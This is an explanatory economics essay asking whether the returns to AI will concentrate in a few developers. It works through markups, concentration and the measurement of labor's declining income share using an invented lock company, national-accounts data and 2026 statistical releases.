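# Will the returns to AI concentrate in a few firms? What the fall in labor's share of income can and cannot show

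## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7 percent of business output as pay and benefits, the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If advanced AI pushes that share lower, will the income workers lose go to the few companies that develop it?

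Economists have argued for two centuries over how income is divided between workers and owners. David Ricardo called this the principal problem of political economy in 1817. By the 1930s, the puzzle was how little the division changed. John Maynard Keynes thought its stability was something of a miracle. Nicholas Kaldor later listed that stability among the basic facts of economic growth, while Robert Solow suspected it was an illusion. Karabarbounis (2023) recounts this history in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* and documents a decline in labor's share in most American industries and most large economies.

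The worry about AI starts from the fact that some sources of income are more widely held than others. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that the ability to do mental work is naturally spread out, because everyone has one brain, and that capital is less so. It ranks AI services as the least spread out, because frontier models cost so much to train that a handful of firms dominate. If that ordering is right, every dollar that moves from wages to AI moves from the most widely held source of income to the most narrowly held. But the ordering is an expectation built into a model, and much has to happen before a lost wage becomes a developer's profit.

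### One firm's accounts

Harbor Lock, an invented company, makes 100,000 door locks a year and sells them for $16 each. Of its $1.6 million in sales, $500,000 pays for steel, electricity and other inputs. The remaining $1.1 million is its *value added*, the amount divided between its workers and owners. Wages and benefits take $700,000, so Harbor Lock's *labor share* is 700 divided by 1,100, or 63.6 percent. For a whole economy, statisticians also estimate how much of self-employed people's income is pay for their work, since some of it is a return on equipment such as vans and tools.

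The company owns $2 million of machines, buildings and software. Using them for a year has a cost even if the company pays no one for their use. The owners could have invested the $2 million elsewhere and earned, say, 8 percent, or $160,000. Wear and obsolescence reduce the assets' value by another $160,000, while a rise in the price of the buildings offsets $20,000 of that loss. The *cost of capital* is the required return plus depreciation, adjusted for price changes, which here comes to $300,000. A fuller calculation would include taxes and risk.

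*Economic profit* is what remains of value added after wages and the cost of capital, here $100,000. Harbor Lock has no loans, so its accountant would deduct only wages and depreciation and report a profit of $240,000. The accountant's figure is higher because company accounts do not treat the owners' required return as a cost. Most of the $240,000 is ordinary payment for the use of capital.

The *markup* is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If a lock sells for $16 and making one more takes $5 of materials, $7 of labor and $3 of capital, or $15 in all, the markup on the full price is 16/15, or about 1.07. Subtracting materials from both price and cost gives a markup of 11/10, or 1.10. The second markup is the relevant one for the labor share, and using the first would understate the share of value added that goes to profit.

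*Concentration* describes how a market's sales are divided among its firms. Suppose Harbor Lock makes 40 percent of the country's lock sales and three rivals make 30, 20 and 10 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of those percentages: 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this index to compare the markets that supply AI, and notes that United States agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about three. A high score does not necessarily mean high prices, since a firm may have won its customers by charging less. The score also depends on how the market is defined, and including imported locks might reduce the 3,000 to a few hundred.

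The last term is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily capital replaces labor when their relative price changes. It is the percentage rise in capital per worker that follows a one percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital. Suppose Harbor Lock's cost of capital halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, the company ends up with 2.8 times as much capital per worker and spends more on capital even at half the price, so labor's share of its costs falls from 70 to 62 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds much less capital and spends less on it than before, so labor's share rises to 77 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the lower price and the added capital offset each other, and labor's share stays at 70 percent. Cheaper machines can therefore lower or raise labor's share, depending on a number that Karabarbounis ranks among the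 most controversial in economics.

### How a markup lowers the labor share

Assume constant returns to scale: doubling every input doubles output. Each lock then costs the same to make however many the company produces, so marginal cost equals average cost. Write μ for the markup on value added. Value added is μ times what the company spends on labor and capital, and it follows that

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\text{wages}}{\mu \times (\text{wages} + \text{cost of capital})} = \frac{\text{labor's share of costs}}{\mu}$$

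Labor is 70 percent of Harbor Lock's costs, so at a markup of 1.10 the labor share is 0.70/1.10, the 63.6 percent already found. If the company could raise its price to $17.50, the markup would be 12.50/10, or 1.25, and the labor share would fall to 56 percent without any wage cut or any worker being replaced by a machine. The company would presumably sell fewer locks, but under constant returns the shares don't depend on the number sold.

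The labor share can also reach 56 percent with the markup unchanged, if the company automates until labor makes up 61.6 percent of its costs.

| Harbor Lock | Labor's share of costs | Markup | Labor share | Cost of capital, share of value added | Economic profit, share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 1.10 | 63.6% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| After a price rise | 70% | 1.25 | 56.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
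| After automation | 61.6% | 1.10 | 56.0% | 34.9% | 9.1% |

The last two rows have the same labor share but different profit shares. The price rise more than doubles owners' profit share, while automation leaves it unchanged and gives them more equipment to pay for. These cases are hard to tell apart in national data. The published estimates that Karabarbounis collects for the rise in markups over roughly four decades range from 6 to 40 percentage points.

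Constant returns are a strong assumption for AI, where a developer spends heavily on training a model before selling access to it. Such a company can charge far above marginal cost and still earn little. In the online appendix to the same article, Karabarbounis allows for this with a returns-to-scale term, λ, equal to average cost divided by marginal cost. If employers have no power over wages, the profit share is 1 − λ/μ. With a markup, μ, of 1.40, the profit share is 29 percent when λ is 1 but only 10 percent when λ is 1.26.

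### What moves labor's share of costs

So far labor's 70 percent of costs has been a given. Karabarbounis's formula replaces it with the things that determine it, and adds employers' power over wages:

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{1}{\mu\theta}\left(1 - \alpha^{\sigma}\left(\frac{A_k}{\mu R}\right)^{\sigma-1}\right)$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the large bracket is labor's share of costs, with each worker's labor valued at what it is worth to the firm.

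*A<sub>k</sub>* is capital technology, meaning how much use the firm gets from each machine. Better machines lower the labor share if σ is above 1 and raise it if σ is below 1. *R* is the cost of capital relative to the price of the product, and a fall in *R* has the same effect as a rise in *A<sub>k</sub>*. This is a problem for researchers because they can estimate the cost of capital from interest rates, taxes and equipment prices, but have no direct measure of capital technology.

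α is the weight of capital in production. Karabarbounis likens automation to a rise in α. Machines take over tasks that workers used to do, which economists call task displacement. A higher α lowers the labor share whatever the value of σ. α may be the most important term for AI, because a model that drafts contracts takes over a task and doesn't just make existing equipment cheaper.

The markup μ appears twice in the formula. Outside the bracket, a higher markup directly lowers labor's share, as in the price rise at Harbor Lock. Inside the bracket, when σ is above 1, a higher markup raises labor's share, but this effect is weaker. If firms everywhere raise markups and the cost of capital stays fixed relative to product prices, wages fall relative to those prices, and firms then use somewhat more labor. With σ at 1.5, a rise in the markup from 1.10 to 1.25 would lower a labor share of 63.6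 percent to about 57.5 percent, rather than to the 56 percent that the direct effect alone would give.

Finally, θ measures employers' power over wages. It is the revenue an extra worker adds, divided by the wage. If θ is 1.05, an extra worker adds $1.05 in revenue for every dollar of pay, and a labor share that would be 63.6 percent if θ were 1 is 60.6 percent.

The formula includes neither the wage nor any technology that makes workers more productive. Karabarbounis expects wages to grow in proportion to such a technology, in which case the split does not change. By this reasoning, an AI tool that doubled what each employee could do, without taking over any of their tasks, would not change the labor share. The formula also assumes that a firm takes the cost of capital as given. If a rush to build data centers drove up *R*, several terms would change together, and reading them one at a time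 would be misleading.

### From a lost wage to a developer's profit

For the returns to AI to concentrate in its developers, four things have to be true:

1. Income moves away from labor.
2. That income becomes economic profit and does not merely pay for more capital.
3. The profit gathers in few firms.
4. Those firms are AI developers, the companies that train frontier models and sell access to them. They are not chip makers, cloud companies, AI adopters (firms that use AI to make or sell something else) or the adopters' customers.

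A fall in the labor share is evidence for the first statement but doesn't settle any of the others. At Harbor Lock, automation lowered labor's share by eight points without raising profit's share. Karabarbounis gives a starker example, an industry of two perfectly competitive firms. One makes its product only with labor, the other only with machines, and consumers see the two products as close substitutes. If the products start at the same price and each firm has half the sales, labor's share of the industry's income is 50 percent. Then the machines become twice as productive and the price of the machine-made product halves. If consumers' elasticity of substitution between the two products is 3, the machine-using firm's share of sales rises to 80 percent. The labor share falls to 20 percent and the concentration index rises from 5,000 to 6,800, but economic profit stays at zero throughout,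 so there is no profit to concentrate in either firm.

Profit can also rise without becoming more concentrated in a few firms. Suppose 200 towns each have their own locksmith, and a new licensing rule keeps newcomers out. Every locksmith raises the markup from 1.10 to 1.25. Economic profit is now a fifth of the trade's value added, spread over 200 small businesses.

The last step, from a few profitable firms to AI developers in particular, depends on how the industry is structured. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides it into five layers: compute (specialized chips), infrastructure (the data centers and cloud services that house the chips), data tools (which supply and prepare training data), models (the large general-purpose systems trained with these inputs), and applications (the products people use). OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but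 sell little in compute or cloud, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon work in most or all of the layers, so "developer" is a blurred category.

Suppose Harbor Lock now buys access to a model that does the work of office staff who cost $200,000 a year. The fee is $60,000, and the developer pays $50,000 of that to a cloud company for computing. Harbor Lock's profit is $140,000 higher until its rivals buy the same model. Competition then lowers the price of a lock by $1.40, and the $140,000 goes to people who buy locks. Harbor Lock's labor share has fallen from 63.6 to 55.6 percent, and its profit is back to $100,000. The developer has $10,000 left to pay its own staff. If the same thing happens at thousands of adopters, and a few cloud companies charge well above cost, profit does concentrate in a handful of firms, but none of them is an AI developer.

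Garicano and Saa-Requejo (2026), in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect something close to this. They argue that customers can change models by editing a setting, while developers depend on chip suppliers with few or no rivals. As a warning, they cite EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, reinvested its revenue to stay ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980. They concede that a developer might pull ahead of its rivals if heavy use of its model kept making the model better, and they think this is most likely in coding.

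Knowing whether the returns to AI will concentrate in a few developers would still leave open who owns those developers. Enormous profits would be a different problem if every household owned a share of the company than if it had a dozen shareholders. In early 2026, the poorer half of American households held 1.1 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares and the next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, which leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026).

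## Measuring labor's share and dating its fall

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the sum of all income earned from production in the country. This is lower than labor's 52.7 percent share of business output. The 49.6 percent leaves out what self-employed plumbers, farmers and doctors earn by working, and gross domestic income includes sales taxes, which neither workers nor owners keep. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) is therefore mistaken in reading the figure to mean that less than half of the economy's income goes to workers, with 2026 on track to be the first such year since records began in 1929.

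Any estimate of labor's share depends on a handful of measurement choices. They can move its level by ten percentage points or more, and they also change the size of its fall, though by less.

### Building a labor share from the national accounts

Karabarbounis uses the US national accounts for 2019 as an example. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in the country, was $21,521 billion. Employers paid $11,448 billion in wages and benefits. Proprietors, the owners of unincorporated businesses, earned $1,554 billion. Taxes on production, such as sales and property taxes, came to $1,480 billion after subtracting subsidies, and depreciation was $3,480 billion. Each row below subtracts one more item from the total.

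| Income total | Calculation ($ billions) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 11,448 / 21,521 | 53.2% |
| GDP less production taxes | 11,448 / 20,041 | 57.1% |
| GDP less production taxes and proprietors' income | 11,448 / 18,487 | 61.9% |
| The same, less depreciation | 11,448 / 15,007 | 76.3% |

The top row uses essentially the same method as the 49.6 percent for 2026, so by that crude measure labor's share has fallen about three and a half points in seven years. Karabarbounis prefers the 61.9 percent in the third row.

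Researchers can measure labor's share against domestic income, which is produced within a country's borders, or national income, which its citizens earn anywhere. Domestic income suits questions about technology and production, while national income suits questions about who gets what. The choice hardly matters for the United States, where labor's share of national income is 61.1 percent, close to its share of domestic income. It could matter more if American AI developers earned much of their profit through foreign subsidiaries.

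Proprietors' income is harder to divide between labor and capital. In Karabarbounis's example of an Uber driver, the tax authorities see only one sum for the driving and the use of the car. The first two rows count all proprietors' income as capital income, which is the worst option. One alternative assumes that it divides between labor and capital in the same proportions as the rest of income. The third row leaves proprietors' income out of the total because that has the same effect. The other alternative counts an average employee's pay as each proprietor's labor income.

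For 2019 the same-share method counts 61.9 percent of proprietors' income, or $962 billion, as pay for work, which makes labor's share of total income 61.9 percent as well. The same-wage method gives the same labor share if the country has 8.4 proprietors for every 100 employees, and 62.8 percent if it has 10. Above 13.6 it breaks down, because it credits proprietors with more in wages than their entire income. Karabarbounis prefers the same-share method because he sees no reason why a firm's technology should change when it incorporates, and because other research finds that people accept lower earnings for the pleasure of working for themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the same-wage method.

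The treatment of production taxes is a smaller dispute, but it explains why published levels differ so much. Suppose a restaurant has $100 left after paying for ingredients, and spends $50 on wages and $10 on property and vehicle taxes. Removing the taxes gives a labor share of 50/90, or 56 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts these taxes as capital income, which gives 50 percent. Karabarbounis objects that a restaurant with more staff needs a bigger building and more vans, so part of those taxes is really a cost of labor. Haver Analytics, a data company, removed production taxes from the total for private nonfarm businesses and found that labor's share still fell eight points, from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, though these levels are several points above the official ones.

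Whether to count depreciation affects the measured level of labor's share more than anything else. One reason to subtract it from output is that nobody can live on money that goes to replace a worn-out machine. But replacement uses up real resources, and statisticians estimate depreciation rather than observe it, so subtracting it brings their errors into the total. Karabarbounis keeps it in. The choice also affects the trend, because firms have shifted toward software and computers, which lose their value quickly. As depreciation takes up more of output, labor's share of the gross total falls even if owners have no more to spend than before.

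Income from housing is almost all capital income. Labor's share of value added in real estate averaged about 8 percent between 1987 and 2021, and the accounts include an estimate of the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Those who would leave housing out argue that this estimate contains errors and that many homeowners are workers. Karabarbounis replies that workers and owners of capital were never two separate groups of people, and that the labor share may be a poor measure of inequality.

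Government has the opposite bias, since accountants value its output at the cost of producing it, with no profit. Researchers studying how private firms produce have good reason to leave it out, but it is the largest industry, and its employees are workers too. Researchers could also credit government with a return on its roads and buildings, but they would have to choose the rate themselves because no market sets one.

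Data for the corporate sector avoid most of these problems because they exclude proprietors, housing and government. The sector still accounts for 50 to 60 percent of GDP. This is the most natural series for a question about firms' profits, though tax law creates a separate weakness in it.

### The size of the fall and its date

Karabarbounis built six American series from 1929 to 2022, one for each reasonable combination of these choices. He measured the trend in each with four statistical methods and took the median, because the difference between the first and last years depends too much on which years are chosen. His whole-economy series fell by 9.1 points when measured from 1946 but by only 1.0 when measured from 1929. The table gives the trend since 1946 in percentage points, followed by the change per decade within shorter periods. The periods in the last two columns come from his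 online appendix.

| Series | Total since 1946 | 1971–95, per decade | 1996–2022, per decade | 1976–99, per decade | 2000–22, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, same share for proprietors | −6.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Whole economy, same wage for proprietors | −9.3 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Without housing | −4.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Without government | −8.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
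| With a return on government assets | −5.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 | 0.2 | −2.9 |
| Corporate | −7.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Median | −6.9 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −2.6 |

All six series fell, by a median of 6.9 points, and the fall was twice as fast after 1996 as in the 25 years before. The columns on the right show that the earlier decline depends on the dates chosen. Measuring from 1976 to 1999 instead of from 1971 to 1995 removes nearly all of it. The decline after 2000 remains under any such shift and is at least 2.3 points per decade in every series.

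Other sources date the start of the fall to the same period. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) reports that labor's share stayed around 63 percent through the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. S&P Global (2026) reports averages of 62.4 percent for the 1980s, 61.7 percent for the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. Most of the fall therefore came before large language models were commercially available.

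It also took place inside industries. Karabarbounis compared 1987–2003 with 2005–2021 and found a lower labor share in 16 of 20 industries, with drops of about 12 points in manufacturing, 14 in wholesale trade and 5 in health care. The exceptions were agriculture, utilities, arts and entertainment, and a miscellaneous group of services. One might have expected the national figure to fall because the economy moved toward industries that employ few people. To test this, economists split the change into two parts, one from each industry's own share and one from the changing sizes of industries. Roughly all of the fall belongs to the first part. (A shift in sales from one firm to another within an industry would also end up there, so the result doesn't rule out a role for large firms.)

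Abroad, labor's share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including China, India, Germany, Japan and Mexico. It rose in Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. Among the 27 countries with data from 1980 to 2019, which produce about half of the world's output, the median fall was 6.7 points. A wider group of 57 countries has data only from 1995. The median fall there was 2.5 points, and labor's share rose in more than a quarter of the countries. The smaller median does not show that the decline slowed, because it covers a shorter period and many more countries.

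Karabarbounis thinks this pattern counts against explanations based on measurement, because countries as different as India and the United States are unlikely to have had the same changes in their housing or government sectors. This argument is persuasive for housing and for quirks of American tax law, but less so for accounting rules, since most statistical agencies follow a common international manual and a change in it affects many countries' figures.

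### Reading the 2026 figures

News reports usually cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share series for nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The series leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves. It peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Each figure the Bureau published between May and December 2026 was a record low when it came out.

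| Published in | Quarter of 2026 | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| May | First | 54.1% |
| June | First, revised | 53.7% |
| August | Second | 52.9% |
| September | Second, revised | 52.8% |
| November | Third | 53.0% |
| December | Third, revised | 52.7% |

In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share at 52.8 percent for the second quarter, yet in November it described the third quarter's 53.0 percent as the lowest in the series. Between the two releases, on September 30, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, published an annual update that revised the data on output and pay back to 2021. For 53.0 percent to be a record low, the revised second-quarter figure must have been at least as high. Comparing 53.0 percent with the September figure would therefore wrongly suggest that workers gained ground over the summer. A week after the November release,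 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, was still citing 52.8 percent, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of labor's share in the third quarter by 0.3 points. It raised its estimate of output growth that quarter, which lowered the growth of pay per unit of output by 1.3 percentage points at an annual rate. It also lowered the second quarter's growth in pay per unit of output by 1.0 point, because hourly pay had grown less than first estimated. An annual rate is about four times the change in the quarter itself, so the two revisions together reduced pay per unit of output by about 0.6 percent. If prices were unrevised, that lowers a labor share of 53.0 percent by 0.3 points, which accounts for the whole revision. More than two-fifths of the change in the third-quarter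 share therefore came from new information about the second quarter.

Revisions to labor's share can be large compared with its trend. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported the first quarter at 54.1 percent in May, and a month later Quartz (2026) reported 53.7 percent for the same quarter. At the median pace of decline, 2.2 points per decade, labor's share takes nearly two years to fall 0.4 points. A single quarter therefore can't show whether the decline has sped up, and neither can two quarters taken from different releases. Comparing several quarters from the same release is safer.

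Changes over a full year are more informative. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, an economist who blogs as econjared, explains that the percentage change in labor's share equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew 0.7 percent faster than consumer prices, and productivity grew 2.4 percent. By this rule, labor's share fell by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 of a percentage point. The estimate is rough because the prices businesses charge can move differently from consumer prices. Still, a fall of 0.9 points in a year would be about four times the usual pace.

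Researchers at the New York Fed compared the years since the pandemic with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, labor's share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. The researchers thought the latest cycle looked more like the older ones, with a sharp rise at the start of the pandemic followed by a decline to 1.6 points below the previous level, again almost entirely within industries. They saw little evidence that this episode would turn out differently from earlier ones, but they wrote in June, before the second- and third-quarter figures appeared. Bernstein is more worried, because the share kept falling while unemployment was low, a time when workers used to be able to push for higher pay. The series alone cannot show whether AI contributed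 to the latest drop, and answering that would take evidence from the firms that use it.

### Five objections about measurement

*Housing.* Since housing pays almost nothing to labor, a country that spends more of its income on homes will have a lower labor share even if employers change nothing. Matthew Rognlie also pointed out in 2015 that estimates of homeowners' rent may contain large errors, and Karabarbounis agrees. Excluding housing shrinks the fall since 1946 from 6.5 points to 4.5, so housing accounts for nearly a third of the postwar decline. Housing does not explain the decline since 1996, which is 2.0 points per decade without housing and 1.8 with it. The corporate series and the official business series, which both exclude homeowners' rent, have also fallen a long way.

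*Software, research and other intellectual property.* Suppose that $100,000 of Harbor Lock's $700,000 wage bill goes to engineers designing a new lock. If statisticians treat their work as an ordinary running cost, value added is $1.1 million and the labor share is 63.6 percent. Modern accounts treat the design as an asset the company has made for itself, which raises value added to $1.2 million and lowers the labor share to 58.3 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. As firms spend more on research and software, this treatment pulls the measured share down.

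Economists including Koh, Santaeulalia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) disagree with Karabarbounis about this treatment. He defends it by arguing that the design will earn money for its owners later, so it belongs in their income now. Some researchers would remove all investment from the total, not just intellectual property, arguing that nobody consumes it. Karabarbounis answers with the example of an economy that produces $100, of which workers get $60, owners take $20 in dividends, and firms reinvest $20. Labor's share is 60 percent, or 75 percent without the investment. If firms instead pay $30 in dividends and reinvest $10, the share without investment falls to 67 percent. Production and wages haven't changed, so that share is a poor guide to what workers get.

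That argument works well against leaving out all investment, but it is weaker on how to value a firm's own research, which often has no market price to check against. In the 2019 accounts, each 1 percent of GDP that statisticians reclassify as investment in this way lowers labor's share by about 0.7 points. To produce the whole postwar fall of 6.9 points, reclassified spending would have had to grow by more than 9 percent of GDP. The accounts still treat advertising, brand-building and staff training as running costs. Karabarbounis expects that counting those as investment would make labor's decline larger, because spending on them has grown faster than output and probably adds little to pay.

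The best-documented objection is that business owners report some of their wages as profit. In 2017 an American in the top tax bracket who owned and ran an ordinary corporation paid about $50,500 in tax on an extra $100,000 taken as profit, because the company paid corporate tax and the owner then paid tax on the dividend. The tax on the same amount taken as salary was $43,400. It was only $39,600 on profit from an S corporation, a form that pays no corporate tax and passes its profit straight to its owners. After a 1986 tax reform made this form attractive, many owners switched to it, and part of what used to be salary was reported as profit.

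Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, measured the effect with the tax records of 183,000 firms that switched to pass-through status between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, reported pay dropped by 2.29 percent of sales and reported profit rose to match. A change in tax status doesn't change a firm's technology overnight, so the sudden drop is good evidence that firms relabeled pay as profit. Smaller firms relabeled more, and firms with sales above $100 million did not relabel. Allowing for size, Smith and colleagues estimated that counting the relabeled pay as wages would raise the corporate labor share in 2017 by 0.89 percentage points.

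They also found that many law firms, consultancies and investment funds now operate as partnerships, outside the corporate sector. These businesses pay most of their income to people who work in them, so their departure lowers labor's average share in the remaining corporations. Putting them back adds another 0.79 points. The official corporate share fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 57.9 percent in 2017, and the two corrections together remove about a third of that fall. The remaining decline all happened after the early 2000s.

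These corrections don't apply equally to other series. Karabarbounis's whole-economy series already counts part of partners' income as pay, so it doesn't need the second correction, and the first is smaller because corporations are only part of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a law partner who earns $1 million as earning an average employee's wage, so the growth of rich partnerships probably makes the official fall look too large. Bernstein, who accepts the one-third estimate, adds that the owners who gain from relabeling are mostly at the top of the income distribution. The relabeling is therefore little comfort about inequality, even though the money is pay for work.

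The national accounts include stock pay when employees report it as ordinary taxable income, which can be years after they earned it. They never include one type of option, which the law taxes as a capital gain. According to Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2023), as summarized by Karabarbounis, between one-third and one-half of stock options are of this type. The three economists would count all stock pay at its value when the employer grants it, which would make the fall in labor's share smaller if new grants have grown faster than ordinary pay. One percentage point of labor's share was $185 billion in 2019, so to explain one point of the fall, uncounted grants that year would have to be $185 billion larger than if they had kept their old share of income.

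Correcting for profits booked abroad makes the fall in labor's share bigger. Suppose Harbor Lock transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pays the subsidiary $100,000 a year to use them. Harbor Lock's American value added drops to $1 million, and its labor share rises to 70 percent, although the same people make the same locks. Guvenen, Mataloni, Rassier and Ruhl (2022) reassigned such profits to the United States and found that labor's share fell almost one percentage point more between 1987 and 2008 than the official accounts show.

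### How much of the fall survives

It is doubtful that labor's share fell before 2000. The apparent fall depends on which years one compares, much of it disappears when housing is excluded, and the corporate series shows almost none of it if one starts after the war. With the corrections of Smith and colleagues, labor's share in the corporate sector does not decline until the early 2000s.

The fall since 2000 is much harder to explain away. From 2000 to 2022, the trend in labor's share fell about 5 points in the whole-economy series and almost 8 in the corporate one. Relabeled wages and departed partnerships account for at most 1.7 points of the corporate fall, and relabeled wages account for about half a point of the whole-economy fall. That leaves roughly 4.5 to 6 points, and counting the profits that multinationals book abroad as domestic income would make the fall somewhat larger. The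 treatments of stock pay and intellectual property could still reduce it. To cancel even the lower figure, annual uncounted stock grants would have to have risen by about $830 billion at 2019 incomes, or 7 percent of all employee compensation, which is hard to believe. Intellectual property would need to have added about 6 percent of GDP since 2000. It could plausibly account for part of the fall. Whether that part is real depends on whether a firm's spending on research is income to its owners, and economists who agree on every number can still disagree about that.

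## Separating profit from the cost of capital

Even after corrections for relabeled wages and departed partnerships, American workers' share of income has fallen by roughly 4.5 to 6 percentage points since 2000, and owners have received the difference. Only economic profit, the part of owners' income left after the cost of capital, would be evidence that a few firms are earning more than the rest.

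Suppose a new warehouse robot earns its owners 20 percent a year when similar investments earn 8 percent. Other investors buy the same robots, warehouses cut their prices to fill the extra space, and the return drops back toward 8 percent. Warehouse workers may have lost income permanently, but competition has spread it among customers and a larger number of robot owners. The return can stay well above 8 percent for decades only if something keeps other investors out, such as a patent, a license, a product that everyone already uses, or know-how that rivals can't copy.

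Company accounts and national statistics don't separate profit from the cost of capital, so economists have to estimate the split. Some estimate the cost of capital and count whatever is left over as profit. Others infer markups from what companies spend and sell. The resulting estimates of profit range from less than a tenth of value added to three-quarters, which is impossible.

### Estimating what capital costs

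In a hypothetical economy with value added of 100 and a capital stock worth 300, labor gets 60 and owners receive the other 40. If using the capital for a year costs 11 percent of its value, the cost of capital is 33 and profit is 7. If it costs 13 percent, the cost of capital is 39 and profit is 1.

Two points are easy to gain or lose. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, uses a formula that Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published in 1967:

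$$R = (i - g + \delta) \times \frac{1 - z\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

Here *i* is the return that lenders and shareholders require, *g* is the expected rise in the price of the asset, and δ is depreciation. With *i* at 8 percent, *g* at 2 and δ at 5, the cost is 11 percent. The fraction on the right adjusts for corporate tax, because a firm has to earn more than 11 percent before tax to have enough left afterwards. In the fraction, τ is the tax rate and *z* is the present value of the depreciation deductions that a firm can claim on each dollar it invests. With a tax rate of 35 percent and deductions worth 66 cents on the dollar, the fraction is 1.18 and the cost of capital is 13 percent. Leaving out the corporate tax would therefore give a profit of 7 instead of 1.

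The calculation has to treat each kind of asset separately. Barkai gives the example of a firm with an office worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. The office costs 5 percent of its value a year to use, or $44,000. The laptops cost 41 percent, or $28,700, mostly because they lose value so quickly. The laptops make up 7 percent of the firm's capital but 39 percent of its capital costs.

Barkai applied the method to American corporations outside finance from 1984 to 2014 and fitted a straight line to each series. The return that investors required fell from 11.3 to 6.3 percent, and the full cost of capital fell from 18.9 to 13.3 percent of the value of the assets. One would expect firms to respond by buying much more capital, but they didn't, so capital costs fell from 32 to 25 percent of value added. Labor's share also fell, by half as much proportionally. Profit rose from −5.6 to 7.9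 percent of value added, a gain of 13.5 points worth about $14,600 per employee in 2014.

If capital costs fell along with labor's share, firms did not simply shift spending from workers to machines. This is Barkai's main argument against explanations that rely on automation or cheaper equipment alone. But the result depends heavily on interest rates. Dividing capital's share by the cost of capital gives a capital stock of about 1.7 times value added in 1984 and 1.9 times in 2014. Had the cost of capital stayed at 18.9 percent while the stock grew as it did, capital would have taken about 35.5 percent of value added in 2014, and profit would still have been negative. The lower cost of capital accounts for more than ten points of the 13.5-point rise in profit's share.

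The size of the increase is also more certain than the level. *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* (Basu 2019) reports that Barkai, in an earlier draft, used the yield on highly rated corporate bonds as the required return and found that profit rose from 2.2 to 15.7 percent of value added. That is the same 13.5-point increase as in the published version, but the starting and ending shares are both nearly eight points higher. In the published estimates, American corporations collectively earned less than their cost of capital in 1984.

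Barkai tested several ways the increase could be wrong. Halving or doubling the official depreciation rates, or letting them drift that far over time, leaves an increase of between 12 and 15 points. Assets missing from the accounts are a more serious possibility, but adding the best available estimates of brands, staff training and the way firms organize their work explains only one point. None of the wide range of hypothetical missing assets Barkai then tried explained the whole increase. Explaining even half of it would require firms to have had at least $22 trillion of uncounted assets in 2014, over 50 percent more than all the fixed assets in the accounts. Those assets would also have to lose no more than a tenth of their value each year, whereas the estimates for brands, training and organization imply a loss of about 44 percent.

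### A profit share that follows the interest rate

The fall in the price of equipment relative to consumer goods in most of the world gives another way to divide the decline in labor's share. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) attributes roughly half of the worldwide decline to cheaper equipment. A later summary, *Trends in Factor Shares* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2018), explains that labor's share fell more in countries and industries where equipment prices fell faster, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1.25.

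They attribute most of the other half to markups because capital's share did not rise enough for cheaper machines to explain it. Suppose labor's share falls from 65 to 60 percent in an economy that starts with no profit. If cheaper machines caused the whole fall, capital's share would rise from 35 to 40 percent. If higher markups caused all of it, capital's share would fall in proportion to labor's, from 35 to about 32 percent. Suppose capital's share is in fact 36 percent. Profit is then 4 percent, the markup is 100/96, or about 1.04, and labor's share of costs is 62.5 percent. Cheaper machines lowered labor's share from 65 to 62.5 percent, and the markup lowered it from there to 60. In the actual data, the markup rose by about 6 percentage points worldwide over four decades.

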